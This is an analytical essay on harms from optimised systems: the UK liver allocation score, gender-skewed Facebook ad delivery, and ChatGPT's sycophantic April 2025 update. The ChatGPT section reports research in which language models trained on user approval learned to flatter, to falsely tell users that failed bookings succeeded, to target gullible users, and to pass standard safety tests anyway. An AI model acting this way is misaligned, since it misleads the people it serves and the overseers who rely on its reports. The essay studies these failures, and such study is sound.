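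They criticize the liver score less harshly than, for example, predictions of who will commit a crime. Livers are scarce, somebody has to choose quickly among many patients, and medical outcomes are easier to predict than crimes. They accept that follow-up studies found fewer deaths under the score, and they do not think the case against using it is obvious. They mainly object to the limit, and to public explanations that list the 28 inputs but include little about what the model predicts.

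Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies. NHSBT could collect better data over longer periods, adjust the rankings so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or remove age from the inputs. They like the last option least, because leaving out a sensitive variable usually fails to prevent discrimination and can make things worse. If older patients die sooner than younger patients with equally severe disease, a model without age would underestimate their need.

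They also object that prediction favours a utilitarian view of fairness, in which the best allocation produces the most total benefit. Trivedi's patients thought the age effect especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older people more often had disease caused by drinking. No committee would want to set a numerical penalty for drinking, so considerations like this tend to be left out when an institution has to write a formula. The essay argues that the public should choose utilitarian allocation deliberately, if at all, rather than end up with it because it is easier to calculate.

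Defenders of the score mainly reply that every way of rationing livers follows a rule, and that this one saves lives. The reader who defended the score pointed out that the old system also used a statistical formula, with fewer variables. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues argue that if predictions are accurate enough, not using them would lead to more deaths or fewer years of life saved. In their survey of 172 British adults, 91.9 per cent of those asked about a medical prediction thought it acceptable to give a patient lower priority because of it.

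This is a convincing defence of having a score but a weaker defence of the five-year limit, since NHSBT could keep the score and count more than five years. More patients could then die on the waiting list, because some livers would go to patients with years to live instead of patients with months. The disagreement is over whether to prevent the most deaths or save the most years of life. A longer limit would at least be closer to the benefit principle the health service said it had chosen.

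Some harms would remain under any limit on survival, because the score counts days alive but not quality of life. Its objective omits quality of life just as the robot's objective omits the vase in its path. One patient in the joint statement, who was 39 at the time of the transplant, had waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second. Young people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts, can suffer badly for years without being close to death.

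### The warning of 2015 and the review of 2025

A patient group described the age effect through official channels in 2015, about three years before the score came into use. Narayanan and colleagues quote its submission, in which the group said that capping survival at five years underestimated the benefit to younger patients and ignored the extra years lost when a young person dies. The group also mentioned the effect of long waits on careers and families. The developers chose five years because they had good data for that period but not for longer ones.

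This warning was more precise than the one at Facebook, where an employee had raised only a possibility. It identified the feature of the formula that would cause the harm, and the harm then occurred, so it is hard to call the age effect unforeseen, even in 2018. Perhaps nobody at NHSBT knew how large the effect would be. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this, noting that a 2024 paper about the score discussed the limit without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

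Patients had little chance of finding out how age affected their score. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose case the Financial Times reported, learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. Doctors could not override the score, and she could not appeal. She discovered the effect of age by using a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote both Attia studies, had built with his team.

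In 2025 a committee reviewed the scheme for NHSBT. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report that September, endorsed its recommendations that the new scheme not use age as an "unadjusted variable" and that patients be able to appeal. In the draft, the committee also favoured a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to UKELD, and a calculator that patients could use. PSC Support complained that some changes already agreed for the existing scheme had still not been made after more than five years. It wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors had used some of these to help PSC patients whom the score disadvantaged.

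Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-authored both of Attia's studies, so one of the score's critics is now helping to replace it. The last recorded changes to the score are the October 2022 correction and a change in May 2023, when NHSBT stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. It is unclear whether any part of the redesign had taken effect by late 2026.

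A score based on need would not automatically put younger patients first. The two age groups in Edinburgh had the same median UKELD, so ranking by UKELD alone would favour neither. If older patients die sooner at that level of illness, their deaths on the waiting list could rise again under that ranking.

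## Job advertisements that reached fewer women because women cost more to reach

The liver score's age effect came from the five-year limit in its formula. Advertising software can produce a similar gap between groups without any such rule. When a careers website paid Facebook to show an advertisement for science careers to both men and women, men saw it considerably more often. The most likely reason is that shops and other advertisers were paying more to reach women.

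### How the auction picks a winner

Whenever someone opens a page with room for an advertisement, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

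The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a particular person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advertisement. The quality score rates the advertisement itself. If two advertisements have the same quality score, a bid of 20 cents per click beats a bid of 30 cents when the model predicts that the first advertisement is twice as likely to get a click.

Advertisers generally set a budget and let the platform bid for them. The platform's coded objective is something like getting the most clicks or views per dollar, whatever the advertiser's purpose.

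Suppose a careers website runs an ad without targeting either gender, and men and women are equally likely to click on it. On one day, 100,000 ad views by men and 100,000 by women are for sale. Shops bid more for women's views, so fewer of them are cheap. The prices in this example are invented.

| Price per 1,000 views | Views by men for sale | Views by women for sale | Budget needed to buy everything up to this price | Men's share of those views |
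|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40,000 | 10,000 | $50 | 80% |
| $2 | 30,000 | 20,000 | $150 | 70% |
| $4 | 30,000 | 70,000 | $550 | 50% |

With a budget of $50, the software buys all the $1 views and stops, so men get 80 per cent of the views. The website pays $1 per view for both sexes, so its bill doesn't show that women cost more to reach. A bigger budget reaches more women, but the audience is evenly split only if the website buys every view on sale.

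### The science careers advertisement

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias*, worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They ran the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries, aimed at both men and women aged 18 and over. The advertisement had a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". The website first bid up to 20 cents per click. In the 29 countries where too few people had seen the advertisement after a week, it raised the bid to at most 60 cents.

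Facebook showed the advertisement about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28 per cent more often to men. The table gives the gap by age, calculated from Lambrecht and Tucker's figures. Its last column comes from separate data on the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers for each group.

| Age | Extra views by men | Men's clicks per 10,000 views | Women's clicks per 10,000 views | Extra suggested bid for women, per click |
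|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 15% | 15 | 18 | 2 cents |
| 25–34 | 34% | 13 | 15 | 13 cents |
| 35–44 | 45% | 12 | 17 | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 37% | 13 | 18 | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 22% | 16 | 21 | 8 cents |

The evidence suggests that the software did not learn from women's clicks that they were less interested, which would have been an obvious explanation for the gap. Women who saw the advertisement clicked more often than men in every age group. This isn't quite conclusive, because Facebook chose which women saw it and may have chosen those most interested. The researchers also asked 152 Americans, whom Facebook had not selected, how likely they would be to click, and men and women gave almost the same answer.

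Facebook had plenty of women to show the advertisement to. They made up 54 per cent of its American users and were more active than men. Facebook's tool for advertisers counted 33 million American women with an interest in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men. To test whether the software had picked up local prejudice about women's work, the researchers compared countries using World Bank data on women's education, employment and legal equality. None of these measures was related to the gap.

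The remaining explanation was price. The website had set one maximum bid for everybody, so it may have lost the expensive auctions for women, as in the $50 example. That could explain why it paid almost exactly the same for a man's click as for a woman's, about 12 cents. Facebook's suggested bids support this explanation. They averaged 45 cents, well above the website's first limit, and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men.

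However, the gap in views between men and women only loosely matches the gap in price. Men aged 45 to 54 got 37 per cent more views than women of that age, although the suggested bid to reach those women was only 3 cents higher. The estimates for single age groups are imprecise, and Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on other advertisers' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive".

Tucker said in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that women cost more to reach because they generally make more of a household's buying decisions. Data from one online retailer fit this explanation, since women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to buy something.

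The researchers repeated the test on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter. Men accounted for more of the views than women on all three, including 86 per cent on Instagram. Men also clicked more often on Instagram, so lower interest among women may have contributed to the result there.

### Separating price from predicted relevance

A platform can also skew an advertisement's audience through its prediction of who will respond, which appears in the auction formula as the estimated action rate. If the model predicts that women will ignore an advertisement, the advertisement's total value falls in every auction to reach a woman, even when women and men cost the same to reach.

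In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) separated the two mechanisms by changing one thing at a time. To test price, they ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55 per cent male at the lowest budgets and under 45 per cent male at the highest. Since the content didn't change, only the budget could have caused the difference.

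The researchers then kept the budget and target audience fixed and changed the content. The audience that saw an advertisement about bodybuilding was over 75 per cent male, while the audience that saw one about cosmetics was over 90 per cent female. The image accounted for most of the difference. When the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, the balance of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither men nor women had significantly changed how often they clicked.

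This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the image instead of waiting for data on who clicked. To check, the researchers made some pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. Across the United States, squares hiding stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 60 per cent male, compared with about 45 per cent for those hiding stereotypically feminine ones.

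Finally, Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job to the same people, at the same time and with the same budget, so that every advertisement faced the same competition. The audience for lumber jobs was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female, and the audience for jobs at taxi companies was 75 per cent Black. Price differences alone would have skewed all these audiences in the same direction, so they cannot fully explain the results. Ali and colleagues stress that their results cover only their own advertisements, not job advertisements in general.

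Their experiments also raise another possible explanation for part of the science careers result. Lambrecht and Tucker largely ruled out the possibility that the software had learned from women's clicks. But if it predicts who will be interested before anyone clicks, it may have wrongly predicted that a picture about science would appeal to men. That error could account for part of the 28 per cent. The budget test is better evidence that price alone can skew an audience, and the careers test gives an idea of how this might affect a real advertiser.

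### Why the settings look innocent

Someone who inspected the careers website's account would have found the gender setting on "All". A retailer's account might show a high bid for women, which is legal and has nothing to do with jobs. The price effect is emergent because it appears only when these advertisers compete in the same auction. It is also an externality because a retailer's bid to sell picture frames affects which women see an advertisement for engineering careers.

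Publishing the platform's code would not have helped much either. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that regulators would have found an algorithm that keeps advertisers' costs down, which sounds harmless unless you also know that ads cost more to show to women. Unlike the maker of the American health score, a careers website can't test for the problem in advance, because the result depends on bids that it can't see and that may change the next day.

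An advertiser can find out afterwards that the audience was mostly male, because Facebook reports views by gender. It does not report them by race, so Ali and colleagues had to build audiences from North Carolina's voter records, arranged so that a viewer's location indicated the viewer's race. Because Meta runs all the auctions, it is in a much better position than any advertiser to notice a pattern.

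### The 2022 settlement

The first legal remedy concerned housing, not jobs. The Justice Department describes the case, which it brought in New York, in *United States v. Meta Platforms*. On 21 June 2022 the department filed a complaint alleging that Meta's housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, partly through the algorithms that choose who sees them. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta. It also had to build a new system to reduce disparities in who saw the advertisements.

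This Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it. For gender the measure is:

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

The eligible shares come from all the advertisements that the target audience saw in the previous 30 days. If the eligible shares for men and women are equal and men get 80 per cent of the views, as in the $50 example, the variance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Meta would have to move 30 per cent of all views from men to women to match the eligible shares. The system does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids while the advertisement runs. Because the system responds to the makeup of the audience, it can in principle correct for both price and predicted relevance.

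Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets in January 2023. Among housing advertisements with at least 300 views, 90.2 per cent must have a gender variance of at most 10 per cent. For race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes, 80.1 per cent must meet the same limit, and 56.8 per cent must have a variance of at most 5 per cent. Guidehouse, the firm that checks compliance, reported race results of 81.3 and 58.8 per cent for one period, so Meta narrowly met both race targets. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they used Meta's data. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the department's consent. The agreement kept Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the department.

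### Independent tests of the remedy

Imana and colleagues ran what they describe as the first independent test of the system. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the race variance was always above 10 per cent without the system and always below 10 per cent with it. The researchers had to estimate the target from audiences that the system produced, which probably makes the system look more effective than it is. But the change was also clear in the raw figures, where the audience for a hair product advertisement was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system and 43 to 44 per cent Black with it.

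In making this improvement, the system reduced the number of people who saw an advertisement by an average of 9.8 per cent and raised advertisers' cost of reaching a thousand people by an average of 12 per cent. In four of the six hair-product comparisons, both groups saw the advertisement less.

The targets count views, not people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The women who saw the science careers advertisement also tended to see it more often than the men did, though the difference was smaller. Each advertisement counts equally, so Meta could meet the targets without adjusting the delivery of the largest ones. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19 per cent had 79 per cent of the views. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta exploits this.

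Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit, where it seemed to have much less effect. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advertisement as a job or credit offer, 55 to 60 per cent of its audience was Black, close to the result with no correction. They did not test whether the system helps women see job advertisements.

Advertisers could also correct the balance by splitting their budget between men and women. In the invented example, a website with $130 could spend $40 on men and $90 on women and buy 40,000 views from each. A single campaign with the same $130 would buy 90,000 views, about 64,000 of them by men. Imana and colleagues found that splitting the budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost.

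Employers on Facebook can't run separate job advertising campaigns for men and women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried, and Facebook rejected the campaigns because federal law forbids job advertisements aimed at one sex. The rule that protects women from employers who want to exclude them also stops employers from paying extra to reach women.

A state agency in the United States had more freedom, because its campaign offered advice and grants for starting a business, not jobs. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found that the agency's advertisements on Google Search had consistently gone more to users Google labels male, although the agency wanted an even split. Google can't assign a gender to some users, and a split between men and women would leave them out. The researchers designed a version that included these users, which reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only men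 and women.

### Rulings in Europe

Two European equality bodies have ruled on how Facebook shows job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements in six countries and found that Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on a complaint about this on 18 February 2025. It found that the algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, according to CNN's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). France's Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, calling the system indirect discrimination based on sex. Meta rejected the French ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

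According to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, Meta had earlier told the group that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. That is a weak answer, since Ali and colleagues set no gender target either, and their advertisements for lumber jobs still reached an audience that was 90 per cent male.

The mechanic and teacher advertisements were skewed in opposite directions, so the cause was probably predicted relevance rather than price. Meta could remove stereotypes from its predictions and still show a science careers advertisement to fewer women, because shops would still outbid the careers website to reach them. Monitoring who sees each advertisement, as the Dutch institute expected Meta to do, would reveal both problems.

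## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025: training on user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. Researchers call the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong, sycophancy.

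### How approval becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

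Approval is quite an informative proxy for helpfulness, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people rate an answer just after reading it, before they can know whether the advice works, and many enjoy hearing that they are right.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to check her plan to put her savings into a café. She has forgotten to include the rent, and with the rent the café would lose money. One answer points this out, and another praises the plan. The score for each answer is:

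reward = 0.7 × helpfulness + w × predicted approval

Here w is the weight on approval. The helpfulness and approval figures in the table are invented.

| | Answer that mentions the rent | Answer that praises the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, as an expert rater would judge it | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Predicted chance of a thumbs-up | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reward if w = 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Reward if w = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
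| Reward if w = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Once w passes about 0.23, the praise scores higher and training makes it more likely. The formula has no term for flattery, and it leaves out the woman's loss because she gave her rating before she opened the café.

The weights in the example come from a real trial at Meta, although Meta applied them to separate sets of prompts instead of adding up scores for each answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages users would give a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this prediction and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts per version.

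| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand originally got a heart, so the 28 per cent increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the version with the highest weight began to say goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking, a small example of Goodhart's law. The tone also became more cheerful. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but they found that their approval predictor sometimes marked down justified refusals and seemed poor at telling true answers from false ones. They preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which gained some hearts and lost a little helpfulness.

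### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened with GPT-4o. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A much more detailed account followed on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

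In the café example, this corresponds to lowering the 0.7 as well as raising w. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the new signal.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Expert testers who chatted with the new version did not explicitly report sycophancy, though some worried about its changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour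 "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI launched the update because real users in a small trial liked it. Such trials track thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and how much people use the product. This made the trial a poor check on a model trained to get thumbs-up, since flattery could improve both the training score and the trial result. Facebook had made a similar mistake when it judged a fix for its ranking system by the points total that the system was built to raise.

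The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night, as a stopgap, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. OpenAI could not fix the model in use by editing a weight in the reward, because a chatbot does not calculate its reward when it answers someone, unlike X's feed, which calculates a score for each post. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

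About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many of them to the update. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. These examples show that the update could do harm, but they do not establish how often it did.

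### Which specification the model met

OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the update failed to meet its stated purpose. It probably did meet its coded objective, the weighted combination of rewards, since OpenAI reported no fault in the training software and users in the trial approved of the result. OpenAI did not publish the model's reward scores, which would be needed to confirm this.

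OpenAI says that it considers compliance with the Model Spec when it chooses reward signals, so the objective did not ignore the rules completely. The American health score, by contrast, had no term for need. For GPT-4o, OpenAI seems to have included the rule in some form but let other signals outweigh it. This can happen with a weighted sum, because a model can score badly on one term and still get a high total. The flattery was a side effect by the definition used for the other cases.

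### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had demonstrated the mechanism in an extreme form about five months earlier. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both.

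Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight or hotel, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, and the trained model began telling them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted the model to support habits such as gambling or drug use and rewarded it for doing so.

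Most real people would probably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the therapy setting gullible enough to reward it. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others sound advice. It usually had a description of each user's character, but in a variant without any such clue, it could still partly identify the gullible users from what they said. In that variant, 75 per cent of its conversations with gullible users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users.

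Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after this training. When only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the scores did not differ from those of the original model. The researchers then tried two remedies:

- They mixed in safety examples, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. This improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.
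- They used a second model to filter out harmful conversations. In the booking setting this stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather.

The effect also appeared in models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The experiments don't show how large the effect would be among real users, because the researchers simulated the users and wrote them to be exploitable, and the booking tool failed every time. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. Meta's trial makes this more plausible, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users are likely to be vulnerable. The failure of the standard tests is probably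 more relevant to OpenAI, whose own evaluations missed a much milder problem the following spring.

### Training to win sales, votes and engagement

Companies may also train models to win the approval of other people, such as customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Twenty simulated people compared two messages at a time and explained their choices. One training method used only the winning messages, while the other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience would think. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful and used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for harmful content.

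The table gives the results for text feedback. The third column shows how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version rose above 50 per cent.

| Task and harm | Model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
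| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one case the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A shopper comparing two pitches can't check such a claim, so she may well prefer the more specific pitch.

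The best-known result, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9 per cent in the same task. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes, which Llama achieved, with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation from a separate training run of Qwen. In the sales task, Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, which fits poorly with the idea that success required deception.

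El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19.3 and 18.0 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. Training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to real people as well as simulated ones, at least for one model and one task. The evidence on harm is weaker, partly because El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on only 20 examples of each type, very few for such rare behaviour.

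### Where sycophancy enters during training

If approval were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They used three tests:

- **Pushback.** A user disputes a correct answer to a maths or medical question, and the test records how often the model abandons it.
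- **Opinion.** A user states a view and asks the model to choose a side. A model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time.
- **Advice.** The test measures how often the model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts doubtful assumptions.

| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
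| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
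| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's largest jump on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from a final stage that rewards answers a computer can verify and doesn't depend on approval. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences.

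This is good evidence that approval is not the only source of sycophancy, but it does not rule out approval as one source. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so that data may have passed on some of the effect of approval. Preference training on a fixed set of paired answers is also different from adding live users' ratings to the reward, as OpenAI did.

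The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so their scores cannot be generalized to the leading chatbots of 2026. But broader research on chatbots suggests that the problem outlasted the April update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study of relationship advice in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

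### A training error or the expected result

One interpretation is that the update was an ordinary engineering failure. Several changes that looked harmless separately had a bad effect together, OpenAI had no test for this effect, and it restored the old version within days. The software developer Simon Willison took this view when he compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025). Meta's trial offers some support, since a small weight on approval reduced helpfulness much less than a large one did. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if users in trials liked the model.

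On the other reading, training on approval will tend to produce flattery, which simply became too obvious to ignore in April 2025. Earlier research had already found that people and reward models often rate well-written sycophantic answers above correct ones. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary, argues that ChatGPT had reinforced some users' delusions even before the update made the problem far worse. On this view, restoring the old version reduced the flattery but didn't remove the incentive to flatter. OpenAI planned, among other remedies, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better proxy because people have time to discover bad advice, but it is still a form of approval.

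The two readings differ less on what happened in April than on what to expect next. In the café example, any positive weight on approval shifts the balance towards the flattering answer, but that answer scores highest only above a certain weight. The direction of GPT-4o's change was therefore predictable from published research, but the size of the change depended on OpenAI's choices. To determine how much the thumbs ratings contributed, outsiders would need sycophancy scores for versions of the update trained with and without them.

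Before the launch, OpenAI also knew less than Facebook did in April 2020. OpenAI knew of the general risk and had a vague warning from its testers, while Zuckerberg had heard about both the harm and a possible remedy. A company that released a similar update now could not claim to have known so little.

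## Where incident taxonomies put these cases

ChatGPT's flattering update lasted only a few days, and OpenAI published an account of what went wrong. Anyone entering it in a database of AI incidents would still have to choose a category, as they would for the other five cases. The choice matters because each category suggests a different remedy. Filing the American health score under "failure" suggests better testing, but the score already predicted cost well, as it was designed to.

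### Integration harm

The closest category to a side effect is integration harm, one of six mechanisms of AI harm that Hoffmann (2025) proposed in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. Hoffmann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, derived the mechanisms from more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database that an earlier project at the centre had classified. The database is a nonprofit collection of over 1,200 incidents and near misses.

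| Mechanism | Does someone intend the harm? | Decisive words of the definition | One of Hoffmann's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | "designed and developed for harmful purposes" | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| AI misuse | Yes | "against the developers' intentions" | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | "caused by cyberattacks" | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
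| AI failures | No | "errors, malfunctions, or bias" | Arkansas software that wrongly cut disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failures of human oversight | No | "failure of human-machine-teams" | Reviewers who accepted many of the cheating accusations made by voice-recognition software that had flagged 97 per cent of test recordings |
| Integration harm | No | "unintended consequence of deployment in a given context" | Starbucks' scheduling software |

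A case counts as integration harm only if the system works as intended and nobody built it to do harm, attacked it or misused it. Hoffmann describes the cause as putting "an otherwise functional system in a mismatched context". This differs slightly from the definition of a side effect used for the six cases, where the harm arises while the system meets its coded objective. Because Hoffmann attributes the harm to the setting, a reader might conclude that the same software would be harmless somewhere else.

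That isn't obviously true of her Starbucks example. The company used software to match workers' shifts to the expected number of customers in each store. According to Hoffmann, who cites a 2014 New York Times report, employees' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. The software prioritized saving the company money and didn't account for workers' need for predictable hours and income. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship. She gives no figures for how many people the schedules affected or how much pay they lost.

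Most shop workers need to know when they will be working, so using the software at another chain would probably not have helped. Changing what it optimized would have been a better remedy, for example by adding a penalty for late changes. The Starbucks case resembles the robot and the vase because the objective left out something that mattered to other people.

### ShotSpotter and the police's time

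The setting matters more in Hoffmann's example of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire through microphones on buildings and street lights. Software classifies each sound and locates its source, and a human reviewer checks the result. In Chicago, a dispatcher then sends officers, giving the alert the same priority as a life-threatening emergency call.

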